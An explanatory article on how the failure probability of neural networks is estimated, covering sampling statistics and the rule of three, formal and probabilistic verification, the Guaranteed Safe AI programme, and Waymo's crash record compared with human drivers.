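# Estimating failure rates of neural networks where formal verification falls short

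## What a failure probability is and how sampling estimates it

The failure probability of a system is the chance that it does something it must not do, given the inputs it will receive. For brakes, relays and aircraft parts, engineers often express this chance per hour or per mile and call it a failure rate. The figure is harder to determine for neural networks because training, rather than a programmer, produces the rules that turn an input into an output, in the form of millions or billions of numbers. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves correctly on every allowed input, works for some conventional software and for small networks, but not yet for large networks. Their failure probability must therefore be estimated, most simply by running the network many times and counting the failures.

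### The network as a function

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. The input may be the pixels of a photograph, or numbers that stand for tokens, the words and pieces of words that a chat model handles. The network computes its output through layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. In many networks that function is ReLU, which returns its input when positive and zero otherwise. For example, a ReLU unit with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of zero turns the inputs 1 and 0.5 into 1.5. The inputs 0 and 1 give a sum of −1, which ReLU turns into 0. A unit's output for a given network input is called its activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

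Without ReLU or a similar function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. ReLU turns each unit on for some inputs and off for others, so every added unit can double the number of on-off patterns. This is one reason proofs about networks come to require a lot of computation.

Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on average over a large set of examples. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a model that does well on average can still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs.

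### The quantity and its three ingredients

Wu and Hilton write the quantity they want as

p = Pr over x drawn from D that C(M(x)) = 1.

Here M is the model, D is the input distribution (the probabilities of different inputs), and C is a test that returns 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the probability that C returns 1 on the model's output for an input drawn at random from D.

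The face lock on a phone has all three. M is the matching system, made of neural networks that Apple trained on over a billion images, according to its *Facial matching security*. D is a random member of the population who picks up someone else's phone. C returns 1 if the phone opens. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* gives p as less than 1 in 1 million.

The figure depends on all three ingredients, M, D and C. Apple warns that a false match is more likely for a twin or a similar-looking sibling, and for children under 13. In those cases only D changes. If the owner registers a second appearance, M changes, and the limit rises to 1 in 500,000. C could also be a different test, since a lock can fail by refusing its owner. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a certification standard for fingerprint and face readers, measures the two errors separately,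 as a false accept rate and a false reject rate. At its stricter levels, it allows a false accept rate of up to 0.01% and a false reject rate of up to 5%. It also notes that the false accept rate covers only impostors who make no effort, and does not measure the risk from a dedicated attack.

The functional probability is the chance that the system does what it is meant to do on an input from D. For the same property, it equals 1 − p. If a lock opens for fewer than one stranger in a million, it stays shut for more than 999,999 in a million. The same lock may still turn its owner away one time in twenty, so a figure like "99.99% reliable" covers only the property that was measured, though people tend to hear it as a statement about the whole device.

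Chat models complicate the definition in two ways. First, their answers are usually random, so the same prompt can give a harmless reply a thousand times and a harmful one the next. Some researchers therefore fix the prompt and take the probability over the model's random choices, as in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). The formula still holds if x includes those choices. Second, C is harder to evaluate. A camera can record whether a phone opened, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires a judge. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives three options: a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier and human moderators. A stricter judge counts more failures, which makes p larger for the same model.

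### Can it happen, how often, and how sure are we?

People often confuse whether a failure can happen, how often it happens, and how sure anyone can be of the estimated frequency. A single failing input is enough to show that a failure can happen. The probability p measures how often it does, and a separate number expresses how strongly the evidence supports the estimate of p.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks, and links the estimate to acceptance and certification. The same distinction applies to chat models. Red teams, who try to provoke bad behaviour, can show that some prompt elicits a harmful answer, but as Yang and colleagues observe, that does not establish how often the model gives one.

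The two questions can rank systems in opposite orders. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two image classifiers that both label the same picture correctly. The first makes no mistakes until the picture is altered a good deal, but it mislabels most of the altered pictures within the allowed range. The second makes a mistake after only a small alteration, but it mislabels few pictures within the range. Someone worried about an attacker who needs only the nearest mistake would choose the first classifier, while someone worried about random blur and noise would choose the second.

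Baluta and colleagues give a procedure that checks whether the failure probability p is below a chosen threshold, say 1 in 1,000. Its verdict is correct with a chosen probability, say 99%, unless p is within a stated margin of the threshold. The 99% is the reliability of the test, not of the network. The test can be wrong because it relies on a random sample, but of a hundred such tests, about one at most should give the wrong verdict.

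### Counting failures

Monte Carlo sampling is the obvious way to estimate p. A tester draws n inputs independently from D, runs the model on each, and divides the number of failures by n. If the true p is 1 in 1,000 and the tester runs 100,000 inputs, the model will fail on 100 of them, give or take about 10.

That "give or take" follows from a short calculation. Each run scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent runs has a variance n times smaller, p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root gives the typical size of the error, and dividing by p expresses it as a fraction of the thing we want to know:

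relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)).

When p is small, 1 − p is practically 1, and the formula simplifies to one over the square root of np, where np is the number of failures the tester can expect to see. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 observed failures, whatever the system. If failures occur once in a million runs, observing 100 of them takes about 100 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a paper on engineering simulations, gives the general rule that estimating a probability of about 10^−r with an error of 10% requires 10^(r+2) samples.

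Even that standard is fairly loose, because the formula gives only one standard deviation. The margin for 95% confidence is nearly twice as wide, so "10% error" means that the estimate will probably land within 20% of the truth. Smaller margins require many more samples. *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025), which deals with failures of radio links, calculates that estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within 5% at 95% confidence takes 1.54 trillion samples.

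A system that completes ten runs a second takes about 116 days to complete 100 million runs, and more than 300 years to complete the 100 billion needed when the failure probability is one in a billion. Renting more machines shortens the wait but doesn't change the total cost.

When failures are rare and there are too few runs, most estimates are zero and the rest are far too high. Suppose the failure probability p is one in a billion and a thousand testers each make a million runs. About 999 of them will see no failure and report zero. The remaining one will see a single failure and report one in a million, which is a thousand times too high. The estimate is exactly right when averaged over all the testers (statisticians call such an estimator unbiased), but that doesn't help any individual tester. Wu and Hilton make the same point: once p is far below 1/n, where n is the number of runs,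 the count is almost always zero and can't be used to distinguish 10^−10 from 10^−20. One way around this is importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the failure is more common and then corrects for the change.

### When no failure turns up

A count of zero still carries information, because a high failure probability would probably have produced at least one failure. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Ask which p would make that chance only 5%:

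(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials with no failures, 3/n is therefore an approximate 95% upper bound on p, because any larger p would have produced that result less than 5% of the time. This is called the rule of three. The 3 depends on the confidence level, and at 80% it would be 1.61.

| Failure probability | Runs to measure it with 10% relative error | Failure-free runs to bound it with 95% confidence |
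|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,900 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 100 million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 100 billion | about 3 billion |

Bounding a failure probability thus takes about one-thirtieth as many runs as measuring it, provided that no failure appears. A system whose true p is exactly 1 in 1,000 will pass the 2,995-run test only one time in twenty, and a system with a tenth of that failure probability will still fail about a quarter of the time. The FIDO standard therefore assumes that manufacturers will aim well below the required rate. If a few failures appear, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues apply to chat models. It gives valid upper and lower limits for any number of failures. When there are none, the lower limit is zero, so testers cannot conclude from the data that failure is possible.

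Drug safety reviewers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the drug may still cause them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. If a model responds harmlessly to all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public benchmark, the bound on its failure rate is about 0.57%, or roughly 1 in 175. Kaur also considers how much a result with no failures should sway someone who is undecided between two failure rates. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 520 prompts is 59% under the worse rate and 77% under the better one, so the result is barely evidence. For rates ten times higher, 138 prompts without a failure are enough to halve the odds on the worse rate. Small benchmarks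 can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

These estimates assume independent draws from the right distribution, and real tests often don't fully meet that assumption. The FIDO standard recruits 245 people and compares each with every other, which makes 29,890 pairs. If none of them produces a false match, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.01% on the false match rate. But each person appears in 244 pairs, so one unusual face can affect many comparisons, and the effective number of trials is smaller than 29,890. Pairing about 2,450 people in the same way would give the three million comparisons needed for a claim of one in a million, but those people might not represent the whole population.

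### Why one in a million can be too often

Small failure probabilities matter partly because some models have so many users. OpenAI has more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and they use ChatGPT more often as time goes on (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). If each of a billion people asked one question a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per question would occur about a thousand times a day, and one with a one-in-a-billion chance would occur about once a day.

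Other failures are so harmful that even one is unacceptable. Yang and colleagues give the examples of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, deleting a company's working database or making an irreversible financial transaction. Here the relevant figure is the chance of at least one failure over the whole period of use. For N independent uses, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about Np when Np is small. Keeping it below 1% requires p to be below about 0.01/N. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 × N clean test runs, three hundred times as many runs as the system will ever perform in use. That may be feasible for a rarely used system, but for a popular one, sampling alone cannot provide the assurance.

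### What a proof adds, and what it leaves out

A proof that no allowed input causes a failure does not rely on sampling. It covers even inputs that no tester would have drawn, and it does not have the 5% error rate of a 95% confidence bound. It also does not depend on D, so it holds even if an adversary picks the inputs, as long as they stay within the allowed set. A finite number of samples without failures cannot give this guarantee, because the upper bound on the failure probability, 3/n, never reaches zero.

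Baluta and colleagues note that the usual proof tools need access to the network's internals, handle only deterministic networks, and scale badly, so they often run out of time or return no verdict on large networks. Nazeri and colleagues consider existing techniques not readily applicable to large language models, because the space of possible inputs and outputs is huge and the answers are random. Even with faster computers, a yes-or-no proof would show only whether some bad input exists. For most large networks one almost certainly does, so a buyer or regulator would learn that the network can fail but not how often.

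Sampling can estimate the failure probability p using only the ability to run the system. The number of runs needed depends on p and the desired precision, while the size of the network affects only how much compute each run takes. Sampling cannot give certainty, and n runs cannot give a useful estimate of failure rates much lower than one in n. Quantitative verification in the strict sense aims to do both by proving a sound bound on p, meaning one that must hold if its assumptions do. Those assumptions always include the input distribution D, so a bound proved for strangers picking up a phone does not cover the owner's twin.

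## Conventional software and symbolic models: where formal methods give probabilities

Proofs of this kind are easiest to obtain for programs that people write, because a programmer usually has a reason to think the code works. A formal proof spells out that reason in full.

### How engineers verify a program

Engineers start with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. They also need a semantics, a mathematical account of what each instruction does to the computer's memory. The proof then shows that every possible run satisfies the specification under that semantics.

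A program that computes the absolute value of a number x returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. Its specification is that the result is never negative. The proof has one case for each branch, and both are obvious for mathematical integers. But a computer that stores a number in 8 bits can hold only the values from −128 to 127. Since 128 doesn't fit, negating −128 wraps around to −128, and the program returns a negative number. The proof correctly fails under a semantics that includes this wrap-around.

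Engineers write long proofs in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, where a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if whoever writes a proof makes things up, because the checker rejects any invalid step. A reader still has to trust the checker, the specification and the semantics.

The best-known program with such a proof is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the innermost layer of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, seL4's developers proved that its C code always behaves as its specification describes. This rules out whole classes of common bugs, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. According to seL4's website, later proofs covered the compiled binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and showed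 that the specification implies strong security properties.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, counted 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. The original proof did not cover another 1,200 lines of C that start the machine, or 600 lines of assembly code.

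The proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware. Some devices write directly to memory, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* requires their drivers either to be verified or to run behind a verified component that checks what they do. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the hardware model. The developers know that real hardware has others, such as timing, where a program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

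In practice, the assumptions have held up fairly well. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of a British research programme, that verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Still, the proof gives no probability that its assumptions hold. The failure probability for the proved property is zero if they all do, but the proof gives no figure if any of them fails.

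### When AI writes the proofs

In 2026 writing proofs began to take much less labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's language model, Claude, proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from fuzz tests, which feed a library large amounts of semi-random data and check for crashes, and turned them into theorems about all inputs. Fuzzing alone is a form of sampling, so a run without crashes can show only that crashes are rare on the inputs the fuzzer tends to generate.

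*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test exhaustively. The work took a few weeks. The theorems apply to a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor, with modelled Linux behaviour and a fixed amount of memory. Claude patched some bugs along the way and failed to prove some of its targets, and the libraries may have other bugs outside the tested entry points.

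Less than three weeks later, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) reported in *AlphaProof Code* proofs about the code that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which connect the protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified machine code. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor semantics that readers have to trust, and somebody still has to check that those lines mean what they should. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proving to specifying and modelling. They work for a company whose business is specifying and modelling, but the Signal figures fit their claim.

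A shortage of proof labour was probably never the main obstacle for neural networks. A network's semantics is simple, just multiplication, addition and a function like ReLU. Claude could presumably verify the software that runs a network as it verified the 123 libraries. But such a proof would show that the computer does the arithmetic correctly, which has little bearing on whether a chat model's answers are harmless.

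To prove that a network's answers are harmless, an engineer would first need a specification, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. A trained classifier could stand in for the formula, but the theorem would then be about two networks, and every mistake of the classifier would be built into the specification. Even with a good specification, the proof would need a reason why the property holds. A software library stays within its memory because a programmer made it check the length of the input, and a proof can follow that logic. Training leaves no such record, and it is unclear whether a reason short enough to write down exists. Cheap labour helps with the search for one, and may be worthwhile for small networks or simple properties.

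Most importantly, a large network almost certainly fails on some allowed input, and no amount of labour can prove a false claim.

### Counting the inputs that fail

When a proof fails, counting the inputs that violate the property gives an exact failure probability if all inputs are equally likely. In the 8-bit example above, exactly one of the 256 possible inputs gives a negative result, so the probability is 1/256.

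Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser (2012) made this systematic in *Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*. Symbolic execution means running a program on symbols such as x and y instead of particular numbers. At every branch, the analysis follows both sides and records the condition that leads to each. The conditions along a path together form its path condition, which is true for exactly the inputs that follow that path. A counting tool then counts the inputs that satisfy each path condition, and dividing that count by the total number of inputs gives the probability of the path.

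Suppose a program reads two random bytes, x and y, each between 0 and 255. It first tests whether x = y and, if so, whether x is above 250, in which case it crashes. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible inputs and three paths:

| Path condition | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x ≠ y | 65,280 | works |
| x = y and x ≤ 250 | 251 | works |
| x = y and x > 250 | 5 | crashes |

The failing inputs are the five pairs (251, 251) to (255, 255), so the failure probability is 5/65,536, or about 1 in 13,000. A tester could run all the inputs. But if x and y are 32-bit numbers and the program crashes only when they are equal and among the five highest values, the probability is 5/2^64, about 3 in 10^19. Measuring that to within 10% by sampling would take nearly 12,000 years at a billion runs a second. Counting the failing inputs takes hardly more work than for the smaller inputs, because the tool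 works from the inequalities without listing the solutions.

The result is exact only for the stated input distribution. If y is a copy of x half the time and random otherwise, the failure probability in the byte example rises to about 1 in 100. The program and the path conditions stay the same, but the analyst has to weight each solution by its probability.

Loops are harder because each iteration can add new paths, possibly without limit. *Reliability Analysis in Symbolic PathFinder* (Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser, 2013) stops at a chosen depth and tracks the probability of the unfinished paths. If the finished paths cover 99.9% of the probability, including 0.01% for paths that fail, the failure probability lies between 0.01% and 0.11%. These bounds are sound, and following the paths further can only tighten them.

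### Calculating with a Markov model

Path counting works well when all the chance is in the input. In many systems chance also enters at every step, as when messages get lost or parts wear out. Engineers often describe these systems with a Markov chain, which lists the possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. These probabilities depend only on the current state. A probabilistic model checker takes such a model and a property, for example "the system eventually reaches a failure state", and calculates the probability that the property is true. Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker developed PRISM, one of the most widely used tools for this.

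Consider a device that sends a message. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90. With probability 0.09 the message gets lost and the device tries again, and with probability 0.01 the device crashes for good. Let f be the probability that a device about to send will eventually crash. It either crashes now, or loses the message and is back where it started:

f = 0.01 + 0.09 f, so f = 0.01/0.91 ≈ 0.01099.

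This one equation covers runs of any length. If the device gives up after three attempts, the probability of a crash is 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.09² × 0.01 ≈ 0.01098, and the probability of losing all three messages is 0.09³ ≈ 0.00073, so the message fails to arrive with probability about 0.0117. PRISM sets up and numerically solves such equations, with one unknown per state, for models with millions of states.

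In *Performance Analysis of Probabilistic Timed Automata Using Digital Clocks*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2006) analysed a real protocol built on the same idea. Devices on a small network use the protocol to choose their own addresses. A new device picks one of 65,024 addresses at random, asks several times whether another device has it, and keeps it if no reply comes. Two devices end up with the same address only if the address was already in use and, each time the new device asked, either the question or the reply was lost.

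The result of such a calculation depends on its inputs. Suppose 1,000 devices are already on the network, so the new one picks a used address with a probability of 1,000/65,024. If it asks four times, and each exchange fails independently with a probability of 10%, the chance of a clash on the first pick is 1 in 650,240. But interference often lasts for a while, and if the four exchanges always succeed or fail together, the chance is about 1 in 650, a thousand times higher. A model checker calculates correctly in both cases, but the engineer has to know which one describes the network.

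The method also works for systems that plan. *Probabilistic Planning with Formal Performance Guarantees for Mobile Service Robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a robot that carries out tasks in an office. The model is a map of locations, in which each connection has a probability that the robot gets through at a given time of day, estimated from its earlier trips. A logical formula specifies the task, such as visiting certain rooms while staying out of another. Because the robot can choose its route, the model is a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices. Before the robot sets off, the planner finds the choices that make success most likely and calculates the probability of success. That probability is only as accurate as the estimates for the connections.

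### What a trained network lacks

These methods succeed because people designed the systems in understandable pieces. The byte program has three paths, each corresponding to a condition that a programmer chose. Path counting also applies in principle to ReLU networks, because each unit is either on or off, like a branch, and the path conditions are linear inequalities. But 100 units allow up to 2^100, or about 10^30, on-off patterns, and most have no known meaning that would let an analyst set aside whole groups of them. Even yes-or-no questions about fairly small networks can be very hard to decide.

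Conventional programs also have parts with their own specifications. Once engineers have proved that a function sorts a list, they can use that result in later proofs without re-examining the function's code. A unit or layer in a network has no such specification, because training adjusts all the weights together to improve the final output, and the same unit may contribute to many unrelated behaviours. An analyst can bound each layer's output and use those bounds to analyse the next layer, but the bounds tend to become very loose from layer to layer.

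Finally, the Markov models contain a probability for every step and an assumption about which steps depend on each other. We can easily measure how often a unit in a neural network is on, but we can't simply multiply those frequencies, because the units receive the same inputs and their activations rise and fall together. As in the example of the lost messages, a wrong assumption about dependence can change the answer a thousandfold.

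Engineers can get around this by treating the whole network as one component. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from camera images. They counted how often the network mistook each position for another on a set of test images, and entered these frequencies in a Markov chain of the taxiing aircraft. PRISM could then calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the runway. This calculation is formal, but the network's error frequencies come from sampling, so they hold for conditions like those in the test images. The chain also treats successive errors as independent given the aircraft's position, which may not be true if glare affects the camera for several seconds.

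### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part system for extending the approach to much more capable AI. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

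A program written by a large neural network can be verified without anyone understanding how the network works. For example, an AI could write a control program for a power grid, and the operator would install it only if it came with a valid proof. A checker can confirm that the proof is valid regardless of who or what wrote it.

One kind of proof gives a probability directly. It assigns each state of the world model a nonnegative number that is at least 1 in every harmful state. From any state that isn't harmful, the average number after the next step must be no higher than the current number. If the system starts in a state numbered 0.01, the chance that it ever reaches a harmful state is at most 1%, since a greater chance would push the average above 0.01. Mathematicians call this kind of quantity a supermartingale.

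For the device that sends messages, we can assign 1 to a crash, 0 to success and 0.011 to the state before an attempt. The average after one attempt is 0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.011 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.01099, which is below 0.011. This proves, without solving for f, that the device crashes with a probability of at most 0.011. Finding suitable numbers is difficult in a complicated system, and Ammann suggests training a second network to supply them. A checker must then confirm the condition for every state, which again requires a proof about a network, though perhaps a much smaller one.

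The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on this line of work, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's first author, and will end in 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifier of this kind.

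Its aims have since changed. In November 2025 the programme cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems to write models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. The £18 million for that work went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, although existing projects, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continued. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its new plan of May 2026 that timely international agreement on such verifiers had become less likely.

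The programme currently focuses on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. Formal proof suits this field well. ARIA notes in its call for proposals that defenders must secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one working chain of weaknesses. A low failure probability on random inputs therefore gives little assurance when an attacker chooses the input. The processor and the code also already have precise descriptions, which supply most of the world model. Energy grids and clinical trials remain among the programme's longer-term goals.

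### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that the approach can work outside software. Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the world's initial state, which are very hard to collect. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that advocates of verification mostly dismiss them.

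The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* takes a similar view of proofs that would require a model of human biology. The speaker compares asking for such a model to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that much of the RNA in the human body is still unidentified. The speaker broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself, in part because developers who limited their AI to that use would lose to those with generally capable systems.

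Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied to Dickson. He agreed that nobody can verify arbitrary systems, but argued that this is unnecessary because engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible. He also expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would lead to many safety applications. He was right about theorem proving. So far, the applications have mainly been in software, where the rules are known, which is roughly what one would expect from Dickson's argument. Another commenter, who also favours designing code for easy proof, still called the proposals that Dickson criticised "wildly unrealistic".

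Defenders can also answer that a world model can be incomplete. It can give a range where the exact probability is unknown, as long as the proof holds for the whole range. Ammann's plan allows for this uncertainty and includes monitors that compare what happens with the model's predictions, as well as backup controllers that could take over when the two diverge. That seems workable for a power grid, where engineers know most of the equations and can measure the current state. The plan helps less if the first divergence is already a disaster, or if the range has to be so wide that the proof rules out almost nothing.

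Dickson's objection limits how low a proof can push the bound on a failure probability. Suppose a proof puts the chance of harm below one in a billion if the world model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The total probability of harm can then be as high as about 1%, and proving a tighter bound makes almost no difference. Lowering the 1% takes evidence about how well the model matches the world, and much of that evidence has to come from observing the system in use.

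## Driverless cars: estimating a failure rate from miles driven

Driverless cars provide one of the largest public records of how a system built on neural networks performs in everyday use. The networks recognise pedestrians, lanes and other vehicles from sensor data, and nobody has a formal specification of what they should do on every street. Researchers therefore treat the car as a single unit and compare its number of crashes with the miles it has driven. The model M is the car with its software, the input distribution D is the roads, traffic and weather it encounters, and the test C returns 1 for a crash of a stated severity.

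### How many miles without a death?

Between 2009 and 2015 Google's test cars, the forerunners of today's Waymo fleet, drove themselves for about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to estimate their rate of fatal crashes.

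In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives the distance a driverless fleet must cover without a death to rule out such a rate with 95% confidence:

3 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

This calculation assumes that no one dies. With one death, reaching the same confidence takes about 435 million miles. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance. If they were 20% safer, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. The human rate also changes, and has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Less serious outcomes are much easier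 to judge. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the cars do no worse.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show, before release, that driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo has since driven far more miles than anyone could in 2016, but it did so by carrying passengers, so the evidence about serious crashes came after the cars were in service.

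### Waymo's record

Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes from reports that American regulators require, regardless of who was at fault. The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's published rates and reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
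|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The exact Poisson method gives these intervals from the counts, if we treat the human figures as exact. For three crashes, the upper limit is 8.8, because a fleet that averaged more than 8.8 crashes would have three or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. The lower limit, found in the same way, is 0.6. The interval for serious crashes is wide because there were only three, but even its unfavourable end is far below the human rate.

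The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, a reduction of 96%. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93, and 9 with cyclists, against an expected 65. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, perhaps because a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. There were 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, too small a difference to rule out chance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, also found a 96% reduction at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

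Waymo calculates these reductions by comparing its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties and on the same kinds of road, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The injury benchmark also corrects for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That estimate is national and may not fit these cities, but without any correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

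The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers and old cars, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober driver in a new car. In a study of insurance claims that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over about 25 million miles than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo also had fewer crashes that set off airbags, by a similar proportion.

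Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it publishes the underlying data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also examined about 50 million driverless miles, deciding for itself which crashes were serious enough for a police report, and published its conclusion as *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies' mileage was not available. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but it compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't show how often their cars crash.

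### Deaths and freeways

Waymo doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its total is very close to the 275 million miles calculated in 2016. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely be enough for a significant result.

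Waymo may soon have driven enough miles to give a clearer answer. Suppose its cars cause 80% fewer deaths per mile than the national average, which is roughly the reduction seen in injuries. Over 580 million miles, a fleet with the human rate would cause about 6.3 deaths on average and would have only a 5% chance of causing two or fewer. The safer fleet would cause about 1.3 on average and would have an 87% chance of causing two or fewer. Waymo drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million in about a year and a half. A 20% improvement would take more than fifty years to demonstrate. The number of miles needed also depends on the death rate on the roads Waymo uses, which may differ from the national one.

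The comparison doesn't cover freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them so far, or snow, because it rarely falls in these cities.

### One failure in a billion hours

Human drivers have fatal crashes often enough that a large driverless fleet's crash rate can be compared with theirs. Aircraft computers must meet a much stricter standard, often less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at one per billion hours, a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Waymo's entire record amounts to about 11 million hours, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour. Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours would take nearly 300 times as many hours without a failure.

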